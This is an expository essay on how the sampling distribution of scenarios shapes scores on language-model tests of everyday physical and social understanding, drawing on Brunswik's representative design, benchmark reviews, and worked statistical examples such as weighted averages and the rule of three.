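# Choosing the distribution from which world-model test scenarios are drawn

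## Scenarios, generators and the distribution behind a score

A world-model test measures how well a language model understands the everyday physical and social world. The tester describes a concrete situation, asks a question about it that has a checkable answer, and records whether the model gets it right. A situation together with its question is a *scenario*, and the test's score is an average over many scenarios. Nobody can pose every situation that occurs in life, so the tester has to draw a sample. The probabilities with which the tester draws scenarios form the test's *sampling distribution*. The same model can score very differently under different sampling distributions, so a score means little unless the reader knows which one was used.

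The term "world model" has no settled meaning. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that surveys more than 400 works, notes that a computer-vision researcher may judge a world model by how realistic its images look, while a reinforcement-learning researcher asks whether it helps a system to act. The preprint proposes a common core, in which a world model predicts the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. It also sorts environments by the laws that hold in them (physical, digital, social, scientific). Everyday understanding draws mostly on physical and social laws. A language model receives the state as a description in words and gives its prediction as an answer.

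One scenario gives the size and position of each wooden block in a stack, and the question is whether the stack will fall. In another, Anna puts her keys in a drawer and goes out. While she is away, her flatmate hangs them on a hook by the door. The question is where Anna will look first when she comes home and wants her keys. She will look in the drawer, because she didn't see them being moved. A model that tracks only where the keys are will answer "on the hook". Psychologists call this the Sally-Anne task, a classic test of whether a child understands that another person can hold a false belief.

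### Why any list of items is a sample

Cognitive scientists commonly describe both abilities as *generative models*. On this account, a person has an internal mechanism for working out how a situation unfolds and can run it on situations they have never met.

For physics, the best-known version is the "intuitive physics engine" proposed in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013). The paper compares the mind to the software that moves objects in a video game. The observer forms a rough three-dimensional picture of the scene, with some uncertainty about where each object is, then simulates what happens next several times with small random disturbances, and bases the answer on the results. For "Will this tower fall?", the model's output was the average share of blocks that fell across the runs. In the experiment, 13 people answered the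 same question on a scale from 1 to 7 for 60 randomly stacked towers of ten blocks. The model's predictions correlated with people's average ratings at 0.92. A version with correct physics, using exact positions and no disturbances, correlated at only 0.64.

Battaglia and colleagues also changed the question, and those results matter more for testing. They asked in which direction the tower would fall, made some blocks ten times as heavy as others, and put blocks of various shapes on a table with obstacles and asked which colour would fall off after a bump. Each time they kept the same engine and changed only the inputs and the outputs they read, and the correlations stayed between 0.78 and 0.89. A rival model that learned to judge towers from geometric features such as height did worse in every experiment. One body of knowledge thus seems to be enough to answer a great many questions, "across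 countless scenes" in their phrase.

Folk psychology, the ordinary practice of explaining people by what they want and believe, has a parallel account. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, start from the assumption that people act roughly rationally. A planner goes from a goal to the actions that would achieve it. An observer sees the actions and has to work backwards, which Bayes' rule allows:

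$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}, \text{environment}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}, \text{environment}) \; P(\text{goal} \mid \text{environment})$$

They compared the model's inferences with people's judgements of animated figures moving through simple mazes. An earlier paper, *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005), had used the approach to predict what an agent will do in a new situation or after its surroundings change.

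The 2009 models cannot represent Anna's false belief, because they assume that the agent sees the whole environment and that her beliefs therefore always match the facts. Representing a false belief requires a link from what a person has seen to what she believes. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) added this link in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, with a model that infers beliefs, desires and perceptions together. The link makes it possible to predict Anna's action from what she saw and what she wants. She saw the keys go into the drawer and saw nothing else, so she believes they are there, and since she wants them she goes to the drawer.

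Not everyone accepts simulation as the mechanism. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* grants that people's predictions match those of noisy simulations on a variety of tasks, but notes that reasoning by rules might be about as general if the rules cover physical behaviour in general rather than particular kinds of scene. This dispute matters less for test design than one might expect, because on either view a competent person can judge an unlimited number of new towers, and any list of towers is a sample of those the person can judge. It is an open question whether a language model has a comparable ability, and the test should help to answer it. A model that had only memorised sixty towers and their outcomes would pass a test built from those sixty but could fail on a new one.

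### What a generator does

Testers who want more than a fixed list can build a *generator*, a program, template or simulator that produces scenarios from parameter settings. For the blocks, the parameters might be their number, dimensions and masses, and each block's horizontal offset from the one below. Constraints rule out settings that make no sense, such as two blocks in the same place. A physics simulation then runs the scene to determine the answer.

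The example of the keys works the same way. The parameters are the object, its old and new places, the person who moves it, and whether Anna sees the move. A constraint requires the two places to differ. If Anna saw the move, she looks in the new place; otherwise she looks in the old one. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, produced 5,000 test items along these lines by having a language model fill 200 story templates and composing 25 variants of each. Because the answer follows from the state of the scene, the tester can produce as many scenarios as the budget allows without paying anyone to read and label them.

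A generator determines which scenarios are possible, but someone must also decide how often each one should come up. Suppose the stack has just two identical blocks, and the only parameter is how far the upper one sticks out. The upper block tips over if it sticks out by more than half its width, because its centre is then past the edge of the lower block. If the tester draws the overhang evenly between zero and the full width, half of the stacks fall. If the range stops at 60% of the width, one in six falls. A model that uses no physics and always answers "it stands" scores 50% on the first test and 83% on the second, even though the same code computes the correct answers for both.

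### The score as a weighted average

One formula covers all of this. Write $q(x)$ for the probability that the test draws scenario $x$, and $c_m(x)$ for the probability that model $m$ answers $x$ correctly (a probability, because a language model may answer the same question differently on different occasions). The expected score is

$$S_q(m) = \sum_x q(x)\, c_m(x).$$

The score depends on the model only through $c_m$ and on the tester's choice only through $q$. Unless the model is equally reliable on every scenario, changing $q$ can change the score without any change to the model.

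Suppose a hypothetical model judges obviously stable or unstable stacks correctly 98% of the time, and delicately balanced ones 55% of the time. Its expected score is 95.9% if 5% of the scenarios are delicately balanced, and 76.5% if half of them are. Both scores are correct for the scenarios used. The tower experiment is a real example. People's judgements agreed with the true outcome only 66% of the time, which seems low given that they stack dishes every day, but the score depends on the sixty towers as well as on the people. Battaglia and colleagues had stacked the towers at random, and they remark that delicately balanced cases may be rare in natural scenes, where most arrangements are more clearly stable or unstable.

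Comparisons between models depend on $q$ as well. The gap between models $A$ and $B$ is

$$S_q(A) - S_q(B) = \sum_x q(x)\,\bigl[c_A(x) - c_B(x)\bigr].$$

If $A$ is at least as good as $B$ on every scenario, no distribution can put $B$ ahead, and the same holds with $A$ and $B$ swapped. If each is better than the other on some scenarios, a tester can find a distribution that favours either.

The candidates for $q$ fall into three broad families. The *natural distribution* draws scenarios as often as they occur in the life of some stated population. Most stacks would then be stable piles of plates, books and boxes, although rare kinds of situation may together make up a large share of life. The *uniform distribution* gives equal weight to equal ranges of the generator's parameters, or to equal cells of its parameter space, whether or not the resulting situations ever occur, so teetering towers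 appear far more often than they do in kitchens. The *stakes-weighted distribution* multiplies how often a scenario occurs by how serious an error would be. A stack of crates above a walkway then counts for more than a stack of toy bricks, and a nurse who did not see a colleague move a drug counts for more than Anna and her keys.

Choosing a family still leaves an ambiguity, because a test involves a distribution in two roles. The sampling distribution governs which scenarios the test actually contains. The *target distribution* is the one over which the reported score is meant to be an average. Somebody who reads that a model "gets 90% of everyday physics right" will naturally take the target to be everyday life. If the test drew its scenarios uniformly from a generator, that reading is unwarranted. With $p$ for the target, the error is

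$$S_q(m) - S_p(m) = \sum_x \bigl[q(x) - p(x)\bigr]\, c_m(x),$$

and a larger test does nothing to reduce it. The average over $n$ independent draws has a standard error of at most $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, so 10,000 scenarios pin the score down to within about half a percentage point, but what they pin down is $S_q$. A tester may still have good reason to let the two distributions differ. Dangerous situations hardly appear in a natural sample of reasonable size, and someone who wants to study them may draw them more often than they occur and correct for it in the average afterwards. That correction needs a known $q$.

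### How benchmarks choose their items

In practice $q$ is often unknown. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers build benchmarks, the standard question sets used to compare language models. The review started with 46,114 articles published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model reduced them to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445. They then coded each article on a common questionnaire, which included how the benchmark's items had been chosen from all the possible items.

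Bean and colleagues found that 27.0% of the benchmarks used *convenience sampling*, taking items from datasets that happened to be at hand, and that 17.1% used random sampling or stratified sampling, which divides the possible items into groups and draws from each. The paper is not quite consistent about either figure. In the results section, they report that 12.3% of the benchmarks relied on convenience sampling alone and that "another 27.0%" used it as part of their strategy, which would bring the total to 39.3%. In the same section, they give 17.1% as the figure for random sampling, without mentioning stratification. Only 7.0% of the benchmarks used random sampling alone. Targeted sampling, in which a benchmark's creators define a space of tasks and deliberately pick items from it, was more common than any of these, with 55.2% of the benchmarks using it at least in part.

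A test built by convenience sampling has a sampling distribution, as every test does, but nobody can write it down, so nobody can say what the score is an average of or correct it toward some other target. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions reused from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, and a model's score on them would not predict how it does with larger numbers. Random sampling avoids this problem because the probabilities are known, but it doesn't guarantee realism. A random draw from an archive represents the archive, so if the archive holds only towers from a physics textbook, the test will too.

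These figures should be read with some caution. The review covers benchmarks of every sort, of which 18.5% are about reasoning and 5.7% about code generation, but it doesn't count tests of everyday understanding separately. It also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. For the 46 articles that two reviewers coded, agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages are less precise than their decimal places suggest.

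### Equal numbers are weights too

A designer who distrusts convenience samples may include the same number of items from every category. This makes the weights explicit, but the designer has still chosen them, even though equal numbers look neutral.

*Dual Exam* (2026) shows how much they can affect a score. Part of it tests systems that generate images or video. The system receives a starting scene and a fixed series of instructions, and has to show what follows while leaving everything else unchanged. The designers wrote 50 cases for each of eight settings, including driving, daily life and web pages. (They call the settings "scenarios", a broader use of the word than the one above.) They gave the physical domain three settings, the digital and scientific domains two each, and the social domain one, so the overall score puts 37.5% of its weight on the physical domain and 12.5% on the social.

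Among the systems with results in all eight settings, GPT-Image-2 comes first with 21.7 points out of 100, and MiniMax H3 has 17.3. But on the setting called Embodiment MiniMax H3 scores 53.8 against 20.9. On the other seven it averages 12.1, against 21.9 for GPT-Image-2. Let $w$ be the weight on Embodiment, with the rest shared equally. The two systems tie when

$$53.8\,w + 12.1\,(1-w) = 20.9\,w + 21.9\,(1-w),$$

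which happens at about $w = 22.9\%$, the figure that *Dual Exam* reports. Equal allocation sets $w$ at 12.5%. Someone who wanted to weight the four domains equally would set it at 8.3%, and on the published scores GPT-Image-2 would then lead by 21.2 to 14.9. Someone choosing a system to simulate a household robot might reasonably go well above 22.9% and pick the other one.

The other part of *Dual Exam* tests ten systems that choose actions, on 1,088 items. Each item counts the same and the designers did not equalise the domains, so each domain's weight is its share of the items, which is 48.2% for the physical domain and 10.0% for the scientific. When they averaged the four domains equally instead, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from sixth place to second, helped by strong results in the social and scientific domains, while GPT 6 Astra stayed first. Astra's lead still depends on the mixture. On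 the 113 items about sharing resources such as groundwater and forests, it has the lowest score of all ten systems in both of the categories that make up the group, so a test drawn only from those items would rank it last. The gaps at the bottom are small, and the 113 items come from just 23 templates, so that last place may be partly due to chance.

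## Drawing scenarios at their natural frequency

A tester can avoid inventing the weights by sampling scenarios from their natural distribution in everyday life. Psychologists argued over this method long before language models existed. The argument goes back to Egon Brunswik, who called the method *representative design*.

### Careful with people, careless with situations

Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, accused his colleagues of a double standard. They chose their subjects so that the results would hold for people in general, then showed those subjects whatever stimuli were convenient. He wanted them to apply sampling theory to both. In one of his studies, 25 judges rated the traits of 46 people from photographs. He looked for a halo effect, the tendency of a judge who rates someone high on one trait to rate them high on another,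 and calculated two standard errors for the correlation. The standard error was 0.04 for new judges looking at the same photographs and 0.09 for the same judges looking at new photographs (for slightly different versions of the correlation, 0.57 and 0.62 respectively). Psychologists customarily considered only new judges. Brunswik thought new situations might matter more, because people are probably much more alike than situations are.

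His student Kenneth Hammond stated the rule behind this in *Representative Design* (1998). Results generalise only to the circumstances or objects the experimenter has sampled. Research on child witnesses shows the problem with ignoring this rule. Some studies found that jurors believe children less than adults, some found no difference, and some found the reverse. Researchers usually filmed one child and one adult giving the same scripted testimony. Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, describe a later study that used 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, with seven mock jurors judging each of them. Witnesses of the same age differed from one another far more than the age groups did. A randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult. The earlier studies had compared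 one particular child with one particular adult, so their functional sample size was one, however many jurors took part.

The same point applies to language models, where the subject is often a single model. *Fundamental Principles of Brunswik's Representative Design* (Wolf, 2005) describes Brunswik's ideal experiment as one in which a few people, or even one, face a large and varied sample of situations. The sample of scenarios is the only basis for generalizing from such a test to new situations. A thousand copies of one story about hidden keys, with only the names changed, provide little more evidence of how a model handles false beliefs in general than a single copy does.

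### What factorial designs do to the world

Brunswik also objected to how experimenters built their stimuli. In the simplest experiments on judging size, the observer looks at objects of different sizes from a constant distance. The larger object always casts the larger image on the retina, so nobody can tell whether the observer is responding to the size of the object or the size of the image. The standard remedy is a *factorial design*, in which the experimenter picks a few levels of each variable and presents every combination equally often, which makes the variables uncorrelated.

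In everyday life those correlations are not zero. Larger blocks tend to be heavier, and someone who saw an object move usually knows where it is. A generator that draws each block's size and mass independently will produce matchbox-sized blocks that weigh as much as paving stones. Brunswik compared such a case to "a bearded lady at the fringes of reality". His deeper worry was that an experiment that breaks the correlations may change the process it was meant to study. People cope with uncertainty by letting one cue stand in for another, and they can do this only because cues go together.

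Even Brunswik's followers found representative design hard to put into practice. In *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage reviewed 143 studies of how people combine cues into judgements, 74 of them by researchers who cited Brunswik or the literature he inspired. Of those 74 studies, 42 used made-up cases instead of real ones. Of those 42, 33 used a factorial design and only three combined the cues representatively. None of the 33 removed the unrealistic combinations, though doing so would have been fairly easy.

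### The 1944 study

Brunswik had shown in 1944 that an experimenter could sample situations at random. He was studying *size constancy*, the ability to judge an object's actual size even though its image on the retina shrinks with distance. As Dhami and colleagues describe the procedure, an experimenter periodically followed a student through her daily routine over four weeks, interrupting her at random moments to ask how large the object before her eyes was. The experimenter then made a second estimate as a control, and finally took objective measurements. They repeated this in 180 situations. Brunswik had decided beforehand to record the object's size, its distance and the size of its projected image. He also had the student adopt different attitudes, from naive to analytical, so that the result would not depend on one way of looking.

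Brunswik thus chose the variables but not the objects, which came from the student's day. Hogarth (2005), in *The challenge of representative design in psychology and economics*, points out that the experimenter specified only a process, which made the tasks a random sample of the student's experience. One participant was therefore enough to draw conclusions about how well she judged sizes, but generalizing to other people would have required more participants.

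Brunswik argued that sizes can be sampled at random because the sizes a person attends to have a distribution. Physical sizes as such have no particular distribution, since one can measure the distance between any two points. He reported that attended sizes cluster around a typical value and that their logarithms are roughly normally distributed. Similarly, "all possible situations" has no natural frequencies, so a random sample of situations has to come from a set that does, such as "what this student encountered in these four weeks".

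### Where a tester can find natural scenarios

To repeat this for a language model, a tester needs a *sampling frame*, the list, archive or procedure from which to draw scenarios. The tester also needs a rule for turning each situation into a question. Brunswik always asked about size, but an ordinary moment in a kitchen doesn't suggest one particular question. If item writers choose freely, they will tend to ask about whatever is interesting, which makes the questions unnatural even when the situations are ordinary. Fixing a rule in advance avoids this, such as always asking "Where will each object be in ten seconds?" or "What will this person do next?"

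The closest descendant of the 1944 study is *experience sampling*, in which people receive phone prompts at random moments to report what is going on. Hogarth used it to study the feedback people get on their decisions. He contacted 34 students and executives up to four times a day for up to two weeks, and collected about 1,200 decisions. For a world-model test, participants could describe the scene, then report again a few minutes later to supply the answer. The population would then be those participants' waking moments over that period. Some moments will be missing because people don't answer while they are driving, quarrelling or carrying something hot, when physical and social understanding matters a good deal. The descriptions will also leave out whatever the writer takes for granted.

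Sampling moments at random favours situations that last. Suppose someone has twenty small mishaps a day, each lasting ten seconds. They take up 200 seconds of sixteen waking hours, or 0.35% of the time, so 1,200 prompts would catch about four of them, while an afternoon at a desk would appear many times. Scenarios can reasonably be weighted by their share of moments or their share of events, but a tester has to decide which one the score should reflect.

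Video from wearable cameras makes it easier to count events. An annotator can go through an hour of footage, mark where each event begins and ends, and draw scenarios from the list. The recording often contains the answer too, because it shows what happened next. This sampling frame represents the recorded hours of people who agreed to wear a camera. These people are unlikely to be typical, they can switch the camera off in private or confidential situations, and they may behave differently while it is running. Video also works better for physical questions than for social ones. It can show that Anna left the room before her flatmate moved the keys, but the annotator has to infer what she believed.

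Text is far easier to collect than direct observations of people, and there is far more of it. Dhami and colleagues cite a study by Anderson and Schooler, who wanted to know how often people need particular pieces of information. Ideally they would have followed people around, but they instead analysed 25 hours of transcribed speech involving children, two years of front-page headlines from the *New York Times*, and three years of Anderson's e-mail. These archives represent three very different populations, and none represents everyday life.

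Situations occur at different frequencies in text than in life because of *reporting bias*, the tendency to write about what seems worth mentioning. Hardly anybody records that they put a cup on a table and it stayed there. If $p(x)$ is how often a situation occurs and $r(x)$ is the chance that somebody writes it down, its frequency in text is proportional to $p(x)\,r(x)$. Suppose one stack of dishes in a thousand falls over, and people write about half of the stacks that fall but only one in a thousand of those that stand. About a third of the stacks in the resulting text will fall. A tester who knew $r(x)$ could correct for this bias, but it is rarely known, and no correction can recover a situation that nobody writes about. Another problem is that a language model may have been trained on the same passages.

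Existing benchmarks of everyday reasoning draw on text of this kind. Leelawat and Griffin (2026) note in *Watson & Holmes* that the passages in HellaSwag, a widely used multiple-choice test, come from video captions and the instruction site WikiHow, and that PIQA, a test of practical physical knowledge, was inspired by a site for do-it-yourself projects. People write instructions for things that readers can't already do, so they have little reason to cover the most ordinary actions. Leelawat and Griffin call their own benchmark "naturalistic", by which they mean ordinary language, evidence that arrives bit by bit and open-ended answers. The form of reasoning may be realistic, but the cases come from a detective board game and are not a sample of everyday situations.

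A fourth frame is a log of user requests, which records what the users of one product typed into it during some period. This is the right population, or close to it, for a company that wants to know how its model performs in that product. As a sample of everyday life, logs have their own bias, because people ask about what they don't know or don't want to do themselves. They ask how to get a stain out of a shirt, but have no reason to ask whether the shirt will stay on its hanger. Logs also give more weight to people who use the product often. And users who learn what a model is bad at may stop asking for it, which would gradually remove the requests that expose its weaknesses.

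A generator can follow natural frequencies too, if someone measures them first. Hammond proposed this for psychology. The researcher finds out which cues occur in the real task, what values they take and how they correlate, then constructs cases with the same properties instead of collecting real ones. Dhami and colleagues describe a study in which 21 engineers judged the safety of 40 highways described by ten features, such as lane width. The researchers took the statistics for eight of the features from highway department records and measured the other two from videotapes. For the blocks, a tester could measure a few hundred stacks in real kitchens and storerooms and draw scenarios from the joint distribution of size, mass and overhang. The scenarios will match natural frequencies only for the properties the tester measured. If nobody recorded whether the shelves were wet, for example,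 the generator can't produce wet shelves at the right frequency.

### What the score estimates

With a natural sample, the share of correct answers estimates the share of everyday occurrences that the model gets right, for the population that the frame represents. If the draws are independent and the model answers a proportion $\hat p$ of $n$ scenarios correctly, the usual 95% confidence interval is

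$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

A model that answers 1,080 of 1,200 scenarios correctly scores 90%, give or take 1.7 percentage points. The tester can calculate this without sorting situations into types, which is a considerable advantage because people can dispute any such sorting.

But draws are often not independent. If the 1,200 scenarios come from 34 people, each person contributes about 35, and scenarios from the same kitchen resemble one another. Survey statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of draws per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same person. With $m = 35$ and a modest $\rho$ of 0.05, the factor is 2.7. The interval widens to about 2.8 points either way, the same as for about 440 independent draws. The same correction applies when many items come from one template.

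The interval is for the average over everyday life, which any single rare type of situation hardly affects. A type that makes up one in 10,000 occurrences has about an 11% chance of appearing at all among 1,200 draws. Always failing on it lowers the model's true score by only a hundredth of a percentage point. There may be a great many such types, so together they can matter a lot, but the sample provides almost no information about any particular one.

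A perfect result leaves room for failure as well. Suppose the model makes no mistakes in $n$ independent draws. If its true failure rate were $f$, the chance of such a clean run would be $(1-f)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $f$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a tester draws n scenarios at their natural frequency and sees no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 300 draws without a failure, for example, the limit is about 1%. The rule slightly overstates the limit for small samples. With 30 draws it gives 10%, while the exact limit is 9.5%. Lowering the limit to one in a million would require about three million draws without a failure.

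The rule also shows how little a clean run establishes about a single type. If the type makes up a share $s$ of everyday occurrences and the model fails on it at a rate $f_s$, then failures on that type alone contribute $s f_s$ to the overall failure rate. Since the overall rate is at most about $3/n$,

$$f_s \le \frac{3}{n s}.$$

After 3,000 draws without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 10% for a type of scenario that makes up 1% of occurrences. For a type that makes up one in 10,000, the formula gives 1,000%, so the sample sets no limit. The same is true of any type rarer than $3/n$ after $n$ draws without a failure. These limits don't apply to types that the sampling frame excludes, as text might exclude events too dull to write down.

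### Does sampling change the findings?

This matters because carefully selected items can give different results from random ones. The best evidence comes from research on overconfidence, which Dhami and colleagues review. In a typical experiment, people answer questions such as "Which city has more inhabitants, Atlanta or Baltimore?" and say how confident they are. The classic finding is that people are right about 80% of the time when they say they are 100% sure, and about 75% of the time when they say they are 90% sure. Psychologists measure overconfidence as mean confidence minus the percentage of correct answers, and for years many of them took it for a flaw in human reasoning.

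In 1991 Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting suggested that the flaw might lie in the choice of questions. On their theory, someone who doesn't know which of two cities is larger relies on a cue, for example that Atlanta has one of the world's busiest airports and Baltimore doesn't. Among the fifty largest American cities, the airport cue is right 60% of the time, so a person who uses it and reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated on randomly drawn pairs. But Baltimore was the larger city, and an experimenter who likes surprising questions will choose many pairs like this. If the cue is right for only half of the chosen pairs, the same person will look overconfident by ten percentage points.

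In their experiment, people answered 71.7% of questions correctly on pairs drawn at random from a list of German cities, with a mean confidence of 70.8%, so they were, if anything, slightly underconfident. On a set of selected questions, they answered 52.9% correctly with a mean confidence of 66.7%, so they were overconfident by 13.8 points. Peter Juslin and his colleagues independently predicted and found the same pattern.

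Difficulty could also explain the result. The selected questions were harder by almost 19 points, and people tend to be more overconfident on hard questions, however those questions were chosen. A single experiment with two such different sets can't separate the explanations. Noise in the confidence ratings is another possible explanation. With two options the scale starts at 50%, so when somebody is guessing, errors in the rating can only raise it, and this inflates mean confidence most on hard sets. To address the question of difficulty, Juslin, Winman and Olsson reviewed 130 data sets in 2000. Overconfidence was pronounced for selected questions and close to zero for representative ones. Dhami and colleagues report that the difference remained after controlling for difficulty. This is fairly strong evidence, though the studies compared also differ in other ways, and Hoffrage co-wrote both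 the 1991 paper and the later account of the debate.

Hindsight bias, people's tendency to believe after the fact that they would have known the answer, also depended on how the questions were chosen. In a 1997 study by Winman, 14 of 20 participants did better in hindsight than in foresight on selected questions, but only 3 of 20 did on randomly drawn ones. In a larger experiment with up to 300 questions per person, the bias disappeared when the questions were representative and the same people answered in foresight and hindsight.

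Results from other fields are more mixed. Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that compared how people weigh cues in representative and in artificial cases. Six reported a difference and three did not. One of the six looks weaker because it used so few real cases. Seven livestock experts seemed to use nine to eleven cues when they judged 64 invented pigs, but fewer than three when they judged eight photographs of real ones. With eight cases, it is hard to detect more than a few cues statistically, however many the experts used. In a study of car purchases, the two sets of weights differed but predicted people's later choices equally well. Cutting and his colleagues found little or no difference between representative and selected stimuli in visual perception.

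Selection seems to matter most when the selected items differ from ordinary ones in how well the usual cues work. Many test questions for language models differ in this way because their writers look for cases where the obvious answer is wrong. A model that relies on cues that hold in 95% of everyday situations could do very badly on these questions. That result would be a real finding about how the model reasons but a poor estimate of how often it errs in everyday situations.

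### Objections

A tester can define a population of situations by specifying the people, the period, the unit (a moment or an event) and the rule for choosing the question, just as pollsters define theirs as residents of a country who are over eighteen on a certain date. This partly answers critics, who have said from the start that nobody can define the population of situations. Brunswik himself conceded that his own study lacked a precise reference class. The population a tester defines this way is narrower than "everyday life", but readers can see how narrow it is. There is still a gap between the population the tester would like to sample and the one the procedure reaches. Defining the population as the hours that camera volunteers recorded makes the sampling valid, but it still leaves out the hours when the camera was off.

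Hammond lists a related complaint, that sampling situations is too laborious, which he expected recordings and simulations to solve. For language models he was half right, because presenting ten thousand described situations to a model is easy, but someone still has to find out how often each kind occurs.

Natural frequencies also differ between places and change over time. Someone who cooks over an open fire meets different physical problems from someone with a microwave, and what a guest should do with their shoes depends on the house. Dhami and colleagues mention that a red car looks red in most natural light, even before sunrise, but not under sodium or mercury vapour lamps. They count such lamps as unrepresentative of the conditions in which human vision evolved, but sodium lamps are representative for someone who drives at night through streets lit by them. Brunswik's definition of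 the environment as the "natural–cultural habitat of an individual or group" allows for this, since it ties every natural distribution to a particular individual or group. A tester should therefore name the population and the date, and should not expect a sample of office workers in one country to stand for humanity. A worldwide average is possible, but somebody has to decide whether to weight by population, by users of the model or in some other way, so the weights depend partly on that decision as well as on how often situations occur.

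The strongest objection is that tests of theory need artificial cases. Rieskamp and Hoffrage had this problem in 1999 when they tested which of eight strategies people use to choose the most profitable of four companies. They first drew 30 groups of four at random from 70 real companies. On average, any two strategies made the same prediction 92% of the time, and each strategy correctly predicted between 79% and 83% of people's choices, so the researchers couldn't tell which strategy people were using. They then selected 30 groups on which the strategies disagreed more. Agreement fell to 50%, success rates ranged from 33% to 66%, and the researchers could now see that people tended to switch to a simpler strategy under time pressure. But if they had used only the selected groups, they would have badly underestimated how well the strategies describe ordinary choices, because the average success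 rate was 51% in those groups and 81% in the random ones.

Artificial cases can also mislead, because removing the context can change how people perform. Hogarth describes a puzzle in which four cards show A, B, 4 and 7, and people must check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people turn over only the A, or the A and the 4, but the correct choice is the A and the 7. When the rule is instead that drinkers of alcohol must be over twenty-one, people readily see that they should check the beer drinker and the sixteen-year-old. Someone who tested people only with the cards would underestimate how well they reason about the drinking rule.

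The same trade-off arises with Anna and her keys. In most everyday scenes, people's beliefs match the facts. Suppose a false belief affects the answer in only 2% of them. A model that tracks where the keys are, but not what Anna believes, could then score 98% on a natural sample. In 300 draws, only about six scenarios would distinguish it from a model that also tracks her beliefs. A tester who wants to find out whether a model represents beliefs at all would do much better to write 300 false-belief stories with ordinary people and objects, and to report the result as a score on false-belief stories.

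## Drawing scenarios uniformly over a generator's parameters

If only 2% of everyday scenes depend on a false belief, a tester who wants 300 false-belief stories must sample about 15,000 everyday scenes. A generator can produce all 300 in seconds, and the tester can draw uniformly over its parameters without knowing how often anything happens in life.

### The procedure

The tester starts by listing the parameters and choosing a range for each. The blocks might number two to six, with sides of up to 10 cm and overhangs from zero to the full width of the block below. The simplest method is to draw each parameter independently and uniformly from its range. Alternatively, the tester can use the factorial design that Brunswik objected to, which makes each combination of levels a cell, so that none is left out by chance. Either way, the generator rejects invalid settings and computes the answers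 for the rest.

Ten parameters with five levels each give $5^{10}$, or almost ten million, cells. A tester who can run only a few thousand scenarios has to pick cells at random, or vary two or three parameters and hold the others fixed. *Latin hypercube sampling* is a compromise that cuts each parameter's range into as many slices as there are scenarios and uses every slice once. This covers each parameter evenly individually, although most combinations never appear.

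Gandhi and colleagues used cells for BigToM, a test made up of 5,000 social stories. They drew up a *causal template*, an outline of which parts of a story cause which others. GPT-4 wrote one sentence for each slot in the template, and the researchers combined the sentences into different versions of each story. In one story, a barista called Noor wants to make a drink with oat milk and fills a pitcher with it, so she believes that the pitcher holds oat milk. A coworker then swaps it for almond milk. Noor ends up with a true belief in versions where she sees the swap and a false one in versions where she doesn't. The versions also differ in whether they state her original belief and in whether the question is about what she believes or what she will do. In some control versions, a musician starts to play and nobody touches the milk. Every story appears in every version, so each of the 25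 conditions has 200 items.

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to video, using photorealistic scenes built in a game engine, with four videos of each. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path that may or may not be blocked by bricks, and it either rolls straight on or changes course. Rolling straight on is possible only without the bricks, and changing course only with them. A model has to judge whether each video is physically possible. Each movement of the ball appears once as possible and once as impossible, so a model that considers only the movement scores 50%. The test has 1,416 videos, of which 1,012 form the main set, 344 form a set whose answers the designers keep secret, and 60 are for calibration. The designers chose the scenes themselves, so only the four combinations within each scene are uniformly distributed.

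In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) wrote programs that generate problems from explicit parameters. One task is to count how often each of several words occurs in a text, and its parameters are the number of words and the length of the text. Another is to pick which of four assignments of "true" and "false" makes a logical formula true. Its parameters are the depth of the formula (how many layers of "and", "or" and "not" are nested inside one another) and the number of different propositions it can contain. A third is to plan a trip within a budget. These tasks show the method clearly, though they don't test everyday physical or social understanding. The researchers chose a few values for each parameter and generated 20 random problems for every combination.

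### Finding the parameter behind a failure

The main advantage of this design is that it measures every cell equally well. If a tester spreads $N$ scenarios evenly over $k$ cells, the standard error of the score in each cell is at most

$$0.5\sqrt{\frac{k}{N}}.$$

With 200 items per cell, as in BigToM, the standard error of the accuracy in each cell is at most 3.5 percentage points. A sample drawn at natural frequencies reaches this precision only for common situations. With the same number of items in every cell, the tester can change one parameter at a time and see where the model starts to fail.

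Malek and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1 answered 100% of the logic problems correctly at depth 4, 73% at depth 8 and 35% at depth 12, when formulas drew on up to 16 propositions. Guessing would give 25%. With only eight propositions, the scores were 98%, 80% and 43%, so depth seems to matter much more than the number of propositions. In the travel task, with 20 cities, DeepSeek's R1 solved 55% of the problems when the trip had to include five different cities and 5% when it had to include eight. A problem counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. Each combination of settings had 20 problems, so the standard error can be as large as 11 points. The difference between 35% and 43% could therefore easily be chance, though the drop from 100% to 35% is far too large to be.

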